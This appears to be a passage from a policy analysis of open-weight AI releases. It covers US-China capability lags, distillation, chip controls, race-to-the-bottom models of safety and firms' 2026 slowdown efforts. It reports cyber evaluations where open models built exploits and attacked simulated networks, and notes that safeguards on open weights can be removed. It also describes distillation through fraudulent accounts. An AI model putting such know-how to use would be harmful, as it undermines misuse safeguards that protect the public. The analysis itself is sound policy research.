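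Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a useful way to separate these gains. They write a model's performance *p* as:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *i* is the money a developer spends on computing power for training. The function *f*ₕ converts money into arithmetic operations and depends on hardware prices, and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance and depends on algorithm quality. Hardware and algorithms both improve over time. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

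This makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). It also lets a given budget buy a better model (the performance effect). The biggest spenders benefit from the performance effect too, so they can keep reaching new capabilities first while others reach older ones.

Pilz and colleagues developed this model for developers that train their own systems, and they treat the release of weights as a way to avoid the cost of training. In their terms, a developer that downloads weights gets an extreme form of the access effect, because it reaches one level of performance without spending anything on training. It does not get the performance effect, because its budget, hardware and algorithms are unchanged and the next model it trains from scratch is no better. Amodei similarly told ChinaTalk that a developer that gets hold of a trained model has that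 one model, whereas one that gets enough chips can make "model after model".

Published methods and a good research assistant can both improve *f*ₐ. A developer can also continue training the downloaded model, which works like a one-time addition to its budget because the original developer has paid for the earlier training. This can add an ability with little compute. 01.AI extended the length of text that Yi could handle from 4,000 tokens to 200,000 by training it on about 10 billion more tokens, or 0.3 percent of the amount used in its original training. 01.AI was working on its own model, but anyone who had downloaded the weights could have tried the same.

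The distinction matters less when access alone is enough to do harm. Pilz and colleagues warn that some capabilities, such as those in biology, may favour the attacker so strongly that a better model on the defending side gives little protection. A state that wanted to attack power grids or design a pathogen would not need to build the next frontier model, because it could download one that was good enough for the task.

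### Why licence terms do little abroad

Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3 forbids use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", and Meta asks people to report violations by email. When Reuters asked about ChatBIT, Meta replied that any use by the PLA was unauthorised. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that enforcing the ban "remains a challenge" because users can modify a released model for other purposes.

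To enforce a licence, Meta would first have to learn that someone had broken it, then identify the user and prove where the model came from. It would also need a court with power over the user, and a judgment that had some effect. With a Chinese military institute, it would probably fail at several of these steps. ChatBIT was easier to trace because its researchers named themselves and the Meta model they had used.

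The ban on military use in Meta's published terms kept the American military from using Llama, but it did not stop Chinese military researchers from adapting the model. Days after the Reuters story, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. The exception also covered agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to Business Standard's *Meta gives US military access to its AI*.

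Commercial terms are easier to enforce because they apply to businesses that sell openly. Financial Express reports that Meta requires any company with more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement before selling access to Muse Spark Open. A Chinese cloud company with customers and assets abroad has reason to comply. But the requirement doesn't affect a laboratory that uses the model internally, which is the use that might speed up its research.

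### American developers also build on Chinese weights

Developers increasingly start from Chinese models. Modified models on Hugging Face usually carry a tag identifying the model they came from. Lambert and Brand use these tags to count new derivatives, leaving out those with five downloads or fewer and those that only repackage a model for home computers. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026. Llama's share peaked at 44 percent in August 2024 and fell to 11 percent. Chinese models together made up 70 percent in February 2026 and European models 4 percent, which leaves about a quarter for American models.

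On OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, Chinese models' share of the text that open models processed rose from 2.8 percent to 72.7 percent in the 14 months to January 2026. These figures cover only the ten most used open models each month.

These figures classify models by where their developers are based, and don't identify who builds on them. Some of the people building on Chinese models are certainly American, since policymakers in Washington argued in 2026 about whether to stop American companies from using those models. The tags also miss companies that fine-tune a model privately. About three-quarters of downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, and a developer's choice of a small Qwen model for a customer-service tool is weak evidence of which model a laboratory would choose for AI research.

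Chinese weights give American companies a cheap starting point for their products, but they probably do little to advance the American frontier, because the best closed American models are already stronger. They also give foreign developers an alternative to American weights. Someone who wanted a base model in 2023 would often have picked Llama, but by 2026 would usually have picked Qwen.

An American release therefore adds most where Chinese developers offer no good equivalent. This may be the case for models with 100 to 250 billion weights. In that range, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads by May 2026, six times as many as the next model, from the French company Mistral. The most popular Chinese model, one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, had 4.4 million.

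## Whether foreign developers would have caught up anyway

Without any American open-weight releases, foreign developers in late 2026 would still have had strong Chinese models, most of them free to download. Evaluators mostly agree that these models trail the best American ones, but their estimates of the lag range from a few weeks to nine months.

### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI measures the lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2023 at three months, or about seven points. Since January 2026 the average has been four months, or eight points. The increase probably means little, because the scores are so uncertain. Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI published in April 2026, scored 151.6, but its true score could plausibly be anywhere from 148.4 to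 159.3, a range wider than the eight-point gap.

Tiny differences in score can also change a lag by months. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in April 2026 with 149.94 points. OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached 150.00 eight months earlier. If GLM-5.1 had scored a tenth of a point higher, it would have passed GPT-5, and its lag would have been up to three months shorter.

In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared open and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks, such as taking a program apart to see how it works, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched a model five months older.

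The institute also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step job that it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to keep going on a long task. Its internal tests of models from January to September 2025 had found lags of six to ten months, so on this measure Chinese developers were gaining.

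The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, does similar work for the US government with a method borrowed from educational testing. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Model *i* has an ability *θᵢ*, task *j* has a difficulty *δⱼ*, and the probability that the model solves the task is:

*pᵢⱼ* = *σ*(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*)

Here *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI fits the abilities and difficulties to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten.

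In CAISI's May 2026 evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap implies that V4 Pro would succeed 22 percent of the time on a task that GPT-5.5 solves 80 percent of the time. CAISI judged V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older, and estimated that Chinese frontier models usually trail American ones by roughly eight months. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six months, and level with Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, a lag of four months.

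In September 2026 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated that open models trailed closed ones by 4.4 months, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla used data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. It calculated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy.

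| Evaluator | Model | Test | Lag behind closed or American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Several domains | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
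| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Best open models | Task length | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

### Why one model can look two months behind or eight

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which would put it only two months behind. CAISI's results differ from DeepSeek's because of the choice of tests. CAISI found that V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent on three mathematics competitions whose problems are public, about the same as GPT-5.5. But on PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent, compared with 60 for Opus 4.6 and 78 for GPT-5.5. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have picked them because DeepSeek did badly on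 them.

Z.ai similarly claimed that GLM-5.2 fell between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but it scored 42 percent on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6. Developers can't train for a test they have never seen, so CAISI's estimate that Chinese developers were six to eight months behind in mid-2026 seems better than the four months that public benchmarks suggest. *How far behind are open models* also found that public tests understate the gap by almost half.

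The estimates differed most over Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of building web pages and other user interfaces. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 trailed only those two American models. Fable 5 had come out in June, so by that index the lag was about a month. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

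*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the model's release, reports how well it could build attacks on 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The strongest American models ran their own code on the target in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, though it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two government institutes call the results preliminary, and their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 is based only on the browser test.

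A good ranking can also be short-lived. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 had fallen from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index by mid-September as American companies released new models. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports that in late November the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in a way that slightly hurt Chinese models, but that can hardly account for the 18-point gap. The Tom's Hardware article puts the lag at up to nine months if American companies succeed in restricting distillation.

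So the catch-up that Mozilla's trends implied had not begun by November. Bloomberg Intelligence had also seen the gap closing over the summer. It found that Chinese models trailed American ones in performance by 6 percent in June 2026, down from 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Qian points out that evaluations over the past year have consistently found Chinese models behind, while people have kept announcing that China was catching up. Chinese laboratories seem to close much of the gap when they release a strong model and fall back when the next American generation arrives, so estimates of the gap depend on the month they were made.

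### Who sets the open frontier

Some of these lags are for open models and others are for Chinese models, but the two groups have been nearly the same. Alibaba sells access to its largest Qwen models without publishing the weights. In April 2026, its closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2 on the ECI, slightly below the open Kimi K2.6, which was the strongest Chinese model in the index.

The next table lists leading open-weight models from Epoch AI's data. The last column shows how many months earlier the first closed American model with at least the same score was released. These lags, calculated directly from the scores, are mostly longer than Epoch AI's averages, which again shows how much the measured lag depends on what counts as a match.

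| Open-weight model | Developer | Released | ECI score | Lag, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba, China | July 2025 | 145.8 | 3 months |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, United States | August 2025 | 140.8 | 6 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek, China | December 2025 | 146.5 | 7 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI, China | January 2026 | 148.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai, China | April 2026 | 149.9 | 8 months |
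| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI, China | April 2026 | 151.6 | 5 months |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came out 11 days after Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and scored five points lower. That August, a Chinese laboratory looking for the most capable free model had no reason to choose the American one unless it needed a smaller model.

Meta's Muse Spark Open, released in October 2026, is the strongest American challenger. Meta claimed that it rivals and sometimes beats leading Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition*, but Meta's AI chief claimed only that it was the most capable open-weight model from the United States. It trailed the best Chinese models in a coding comparison reported by The Indian Express, but beat Kimi K3 at using tools in Meta's own tests. No common ranking covers Muse Spark Open and all its main rivals, so any figure for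 its release lag is a guess. Meta's closed Muse Spark scored 155.1 on the ECI in April 2026, a level that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex had reached on 5 February. If the open version is about as capable, it was at least eight months behind the frontier when Meta released it.

If a Chinese model at least as good as the American release already exists, *D* is at least as large as *G*, and the release doesn't shorten the lead. Going by the scores, such a model already existed for every notable American open release in 2025 and for most of what Muse Spark Open can do. An exception would be an ability in which the American model is clearly ahead, and tool use might be one.

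The argument also applies to countries without strong AI companies. Iran or North Korea can download Kimi K3 as easily as a Chinese laboratory can download Llama, but running it is harder. Its files are about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends using 64 or more AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware. According to Mozilla, the best open model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Muse Spark Open needs about a quarter of the memory of Kimi K3, so it might well be the best model that a small group can run. Chinese laboratories have enough chips to run either.

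Chinese open-weight models already give attackers substantial help. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks costing about $1,000 each. It did this for six releases of the browser. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten attack-building tasks in CAISI's safeguards test. An American firm that publishes a weaker model with better safeguards gives attackers little more, since they can remove the safeguards from either model and the Chinese one is more capable.

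### What Llama added before 2025

Before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Meta's Llama models were the most prominent open-weight models, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*. Chinese companies then began publishing strong models in quick succession. Silicon UK's *China AI Models Top Open-Source Rankings* reported that by July 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2, DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and MiniMax's M1 ranked above the open models from Google and Meta on LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. OpenAI, IBM, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all published models in 2025, but Understanding AI wrote that December that none was as good as the top Chinese ones.

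In 2023 and 2024, an American open-weight release might have given China something it lacked. The effect on the American lead depends on which measure of the release's lag behind closed models one trusts. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that Llama 3 405B trailed by more than a year. If Chinese developers were 12 to 14 months behind, Asia Society's figure for the earlier gap, and needed a month to absorb the release, it would have cut the American lead by less than a month. If Llama had trailed by only three months, Epoch AI's average for open models from 2023 to 2025, the lead would have shrunk by eight to ten months.

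The longer Llama lag seems more accurate for the largest models because it comes from an actual Meta model, whereas the three-month average runs up to October 2025 and so includes the Chinese models that followed R1. China's original lag is also uncertain. The German broadcaster DW has described China as once being up to five years behind, which would make Llama's contribution much larger. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Chinese open models of 2023 such as 01.AI's Yi-34B, which was on a par with GPT-3.5 that November and so about a year behind.

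### Distillation from closed models

Chinese developers can also distil closed American models. In February 2026 Anthropic traced 16 million exchanges to them, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, few enough for each account to pass for an ordinary customer. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of maliciously targeting advanced American models to extract their capabilities, according to The Korea Times.

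Several leading Chinese laboratories reject the claim that distillation accounts for their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. Z.ai says GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. It attributes every gain to more post-training, the stage after pretraining, as quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). This does not settle the matter, because post-training is when a developer would use another model's answers. It is also when a developer would use reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks with checkable results, without anyone else's outputs.

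Kimi K3's uneven results may be indirect evidence that it was trained on American models' answers. The Decoder argues that its weak cyber performance supports this accusation. American companies block many requests for help with hacking, so such a model would learn good web design and little about attacking a browser. But a company that put most of its effort into coding and little into security would produce a model with the same weakness.

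Distillation can matter even if the accusation isn't true of every company. Distilling a closed model gives a foreign developer something close to the current frontier, whereas the American open-weight models of 2025 and 2026 trailed it by six months or more. A developer that can query Claude through a proxy gains little from the outputs of gpt-oss-120b, though it would gain more from them if closed providers managed to block its access.

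### Chips, theft and Chinese research

Chinese laboratories also get American chips by smuggling them or by renting time on machines in other Asian countries. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. By these estimates, Moonshot used less than a tenth as much computing power to train Kimi K2.5, which came within two points of GPT-5 six months later. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, 2,000 chips could have trained Kimi K2.5 in 12 weeks, and a customs service would struggle to keep out so few. A shortage would hurt more in experiments, failed attempts and serving customers, which require many more chips.

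In late 2026 the chip shortage seemed to hurt Chinese developers. The Department of Commerce tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese customers, and Z.ai postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware. Data centres in the region were left with spare capacity. DeepSeek has been moving its software to Huawei's Ascend chips, which would make it less dependent on American suppliers.

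Stealing a frontier model's weights would help a rival more than any published model. A stolen frontier model has a release lag of zero, so the thief trails only by the time it takes to get the model running. If the company has not yet released the model, the thief may have it before American customers do. Vice President Vance said in 2025 that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for their armies and for surveillance, but he did not give a rate of theft that could be used to calculate the loss. A successful thief would also have strong reason to keep the theft secret. A stolen copy helps only the government that took it, whereas anyone can use published weights. If China could steal frontier weights regularly, American open releases would not shrink the United States' lead over China any further, because hardly any lead would be left.

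Chinese companies also have research programmes that would continue if all these channels closed. DeepSeek published R1 four months after OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, and it could not have copied OpenAI's methods in every detail because OpenAI had published little about them. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a market value of $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. By July it was worth about $65 billion, according to CAISI, so it could raise a good deal of money for research by selling stock.

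### Are chips and distillation more important than open weights?

Amodei wrote in Anthropic's July 2026 statement that China could not build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, that distillation brings Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier, and that open weights matter far less. He was writing about Chinese open-weight models, which he thinks are just as dangerous to the United States whether or not anyone else can download them. Anthropic would benefit commercially from a crackdown on distillation, since its own models are the target. But Amodei opposed banning Chinese open-weight models, even though a ban would have protected his company from cheaper competitors.

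The claim holds up well for American weights in 2025 and 2026. Ending releases like gpt-oss-120b or Muse Spark Open would have done almost nothing to lengthen the effective lead, because Chinese laboratories had models of their own that were as good or better. Limits on chips and distillation may have done more. Tom's Hardware expects them to widen the gap from between three and six months to as much as nine. That probably exaggerates their effect, because rental rules, defences against distillation and a new generation of American models all arrived in the same few months, and nobody has worked out how much each contributed.

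The result depends on American firms continuing to publish models that trail the Chinese ones. If Chinese developers are nine months behind the frontier and an American company publishes weights that are three months behind it, foreign developers who absorb those weights in a month would reduce the effective lead to four months. That would cancel most or all of the gain from the controls. Publishing a model level with the frontier would shorten the lead by eight months.

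Amodei's worst case is a model that Chinese developers train in secret for the army and security services. If such a model exists, the true lag is shorter than any evaluator has measured, and an American release gives up less of the US lead than these calculations suggest. CAISI and AISI can test only the models that Chinese companies have made available. That hasn't looked like a serious limitation so far, because Chinese companies have eagerly published their best models, but the public record would look the same if they started keeping some of them secret.

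## How one firm's release limits what the others can withhold or delay

Each American company decides for itself whether to publish its weights, so if several have a dangerous capability, one release is enough to make it public. American open-weight models did little to reduce the United States' lead over China in 2025 and 2026, because Chinese developers were publishing stronger ones. But a release can change what other American companies are willing to do, as can a closed competitor's products.

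### The chance that somebody publishes

Suppose *N* companies could publish a model with some capability, and each does so with probability *p*. The chance that all of them hold back is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one publishes is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If each company independently has a 10 percent chance of releasing a model, the chance that at least one does is 41 percent with five companies and 65 percent with ten.

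Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that one actor may do something harmful that the others would have held back from, even when all of them mean well and want the same thing. Each actor estimates how much good an action would do, with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The action therefore goes ahead whenever the most optimistic actor thinks it is a good idea, however many of the others disagree. Suppose companies are judging a harmful release and their errors follow a bell curve. If the harm equals 1.28 standard deviations of those errors, each company has a 10 percent chance of mistaking the release for a beneficial one. With five companies judging independently, the chance that at least one makes that mistake is 41 percent.

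They recommend that each actor give weight to what the others think before acting alone. If the five companies published only when at least three favoured doing so, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 41 percent to just under 1 percent. But American companies have no such vote, and antitrust law makes it risky for them to arrange one.

The formula also assumes that the companies decide independently, but they read the same research and run similar tests, so they tend to be worried or reassured about the same models. Suppose half of all models look so dangerous that no company would publish them, and each company independently publishes any given model in the other half with probability 0.2. The average *p* is still 0.1, but the chance that at least one company publishes a given model falls to 34 percent with five companies and 45 percent with ten.

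Differences between the companies instead raise the chance that at least one publishes. If one has a 42 percent chance of publishing and the other four have 2 percent each, the average is again 10 percent, but that chance rises to about 47 percent. This is probably closer to the American situation, where Meta has been much readier to publish a strong model than Anthropic. Some of the difference comes from business interests, which the three researchers' model leaves out. A company that expects to profit from a release may publish even if it judges the harm to others correctly.

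The companies also face the choice repeatedly. If each of the five has a 2 percent chance of publishing in any given month, there is a 70 percent chance that at least one will publish within a year. The average wait for the first release would be a little over ten months.

Foreign developers count towards *N* too. Several Chinese companies publish nearly everything they build, so at least one of them will almost certainly publish any given capability once they have it. American companies' choices therefore mostly affect when a capability is published. If Chinese developers trail by eight months, American companies can keep a capability unpublished for about eight months by all withholding it, and an early release by any one of them shortens or eliminates that period.

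### What a shorter lead does to caution

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) examines how openness affects the leading developer. It considers several kinds separately, including openness about source code, scientific results, data, safety techniques and a developer's goals. Bostrom thought sharing safety techniques and goals was probably good in both the short and the long run. Sharing code and science looked mostly beneficial in the short run, but he worried about its effect near the arrival of very advanced AI. If competitors can use the leader's advances at once, the leader has a smaller margin, which makes it more likely that a developer can win only by giving up any safety method that causes delay or limits performance.

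He called the analysis preliminary and also saw an advantage in openness, since a close race makes it harder for one small group to take all the benefits and all the control. He wrote before companies released large language models. The argument applies to open weights to the extent that a competitor can build on the weights it downloads, which is easier with plenty of chips and the original training data.

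*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models how much caution a given lead allows. Several teams race to build a very powerful AI. Each has a skill level *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

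Take two teams that know each other's skill, and let Δ be the leader's advantage. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is worth about *s* − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking pays whenever *s* − Δ is larger than *s*(1 − *e*), which is the same as *s* being larger than Δ/*e*. The most safety the leader can choose without tempting the runner-up to overtake is therefore:

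*s* = Δ/*e*

up to a maximum of 1. Caution shrinks in proportion to the lead. Suppose that taking every precaution would cost 12 months and *e* is 0.5. A leader six months ahead can take every precaution. At four months it can manage two-thirds of them, and at one month only a sixth.

In this model, the leader's caution depends on Δ, its lead over the nearest rival. If the second-best company publishes its weights, that lead stays the same, but weaker companies move closer to second place, provided they can build on the weights. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. They also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's abilities.

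The model describes a single race that one team wins outright. Real companies release many AI systems, share a market and lose customers after an accident, which gives them reasons for caution that the equation leaves out.

### Three ways a release weakens restraint

Once one firm releases a model that anyone can download, a company that holds back an equally good model for safety gains nothing further from the delay and still loses sales.

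A release's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with available models and tools. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out how to assess it. An assessor names a threat, such as fraudulent emails written by AI, and asks how large it would be without open models and how well existing defences deal with it. The assessor then asks what evidence there is that open models add to the threat, how easily defenders could adapt, and which assumptions the answer rests on. Most of the earlier misuse studies they examined had skipped some of these steps, and they concluded that the research was not yet good enough to say how much risk open models added.

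Comparing a model's risk with that of models already available was meant to test claims against open models, but a company with a closed model can apply the same reasoning to its own release. Each riskier release raises the baseline, so if every company compares its model only with the best one available, each increase in risk can look small while the total grows. Ten releases that each raise a risk by 5 percent raise it by 63 percent in total.

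Free models can also reduce the income that companies use to fund research and safety work. Suppose a company charges $10 for a unit of output that costs $6 to produce. If a free alternative forces the price down to $7, a 30 percent cut, the money left for research and safety falls by 75 percent, from $4 to $1. The company would then find it harder to afford a delayed launch.

There was little sign of this at the leading American companies in late 2026. ChinaTalk argues that release delays would hurt American laboratories, but that the revenue they lost would not necessarily go to Chinese ones. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November. The shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced a training delay, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors apparently did not expect free models to overwhelm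 the company while it waited, though one day's price is poor evidence, since index funds had to buy the stock that day.

Nobody can recall published weights, so one company's release permanently ends the delay for every company, whatever anyone learns later. The monthly probabilities above therefore accumulate, and companies considering a costly joint delay have reason to ask how long it is likely to last.

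### What the companies' own rules allow

The main American developers have written safety policies that say what they will do if their models become dangerous. Senator Bernie Sanders quoted several of these policies in an August 2026 letter asking the companies to pause, reproduced in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its models' abilities exceeded what its safety procedures could handle. In 2025 OpenAI said it would halt further development at a "critical" level of capability until strong safeguards were in place, and Meta said it would stop developing a model whose critical risk it could not reduce.

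OpenAI's pledge came with an exception. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy Sanders was quoting, lets the company lower its safeguard requirements in an area where another developer has released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's.

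An open-weight release would make some of these conditions easy to meet, since OpenAI could download the model and test it. Users can often remove the safeguards from open weights, so almost any monitored service would count as better protected. The condition about overall risk would be harder to meet, because a hosted model that is cheaper or easier to use could add risk even if a similar model were free to download. The clause applies equally when a rival releases a closed model. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules, so the wording may change.

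Anthropic's policy had a similar exception from October 2024. In a footnote, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. In February 2026 it replaced the policy. The new version dropped the 2023 pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This resembles the behaviour Armstrong and colleagues derived, in which a leader's caution depends on its lead over the next team.

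Meta's 2025 framework applies marginal risk to releases themselves. A model reaches the framework's most serious threshold if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. If a Chinese open-weight model had the same ability, Meta could more easily conclude that its own model does not meet that test. The same reasoning can therefore lead an open developer to release a model and a closed developer to relax its safeguards, because of what another developer has already done.

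### Whether open models held anyone back in 2026

Several companies slowed down or withheld models in 2026. On 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Willison, a software developer who writes about AI. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, and cited intense competitive pressure as part of the problem. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, quoted by thezvi, wrote that the leading companies felt locked in a prisoner's dilemma with each other and, "to a lesser extent", with China. In such a dilemma, each side would be better off if all of them slowed down, but each gains by continuing, regardless of what the others do.

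In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. The second step is meant to solve the problem of one firm acting alone. He preferred regulation of all the American frontier companies because it would also cover those unwilling to cooperate. He had thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. By 2026, he wrote, researchers could learn a great deal about this from the models, and an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrived could greatly reduce the danger.

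Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss joint limits, and within hours Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the proposal (Miller 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Eight days later, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan 2026) reported that four consumers were suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI, citing the companies' public statements as evidence. Courts could treat such a pact as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, and existing legal protections cover it only partly, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. An agreement not to publish weights would presumably raise the same problem. The law thus discourages the joint decision that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend, while leaving each company free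 to publish alone.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* points out that Amodei's September essay does not mention open-source models, which the article considers possibly the greatest long-term competitive threat to companies like Anthropic. The article suggests that limits on the industry would serve the incumbents. The omission also suggests that Amodei did not see open models as the obstacle to a slowdown.

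On 30 November Anthropic announced its own slowdown. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the weights better against theft and improve the model's alignment. It had also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse more reliably, and some launches had slipped, according to Constantin (2026), *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days.

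The essay gives some idea of which competitors Anthropic had in mind. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He adds in brackets that they are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is 12 to 23 percent of that lead over Chinese models. If "a few months" means three, it is nearly half of the lead over another American company. The delay therefore hurt Anthropic much more in its competition with OpenAI and Google than in its competition with Chinese developers, who produce most of the strong open-weight models.

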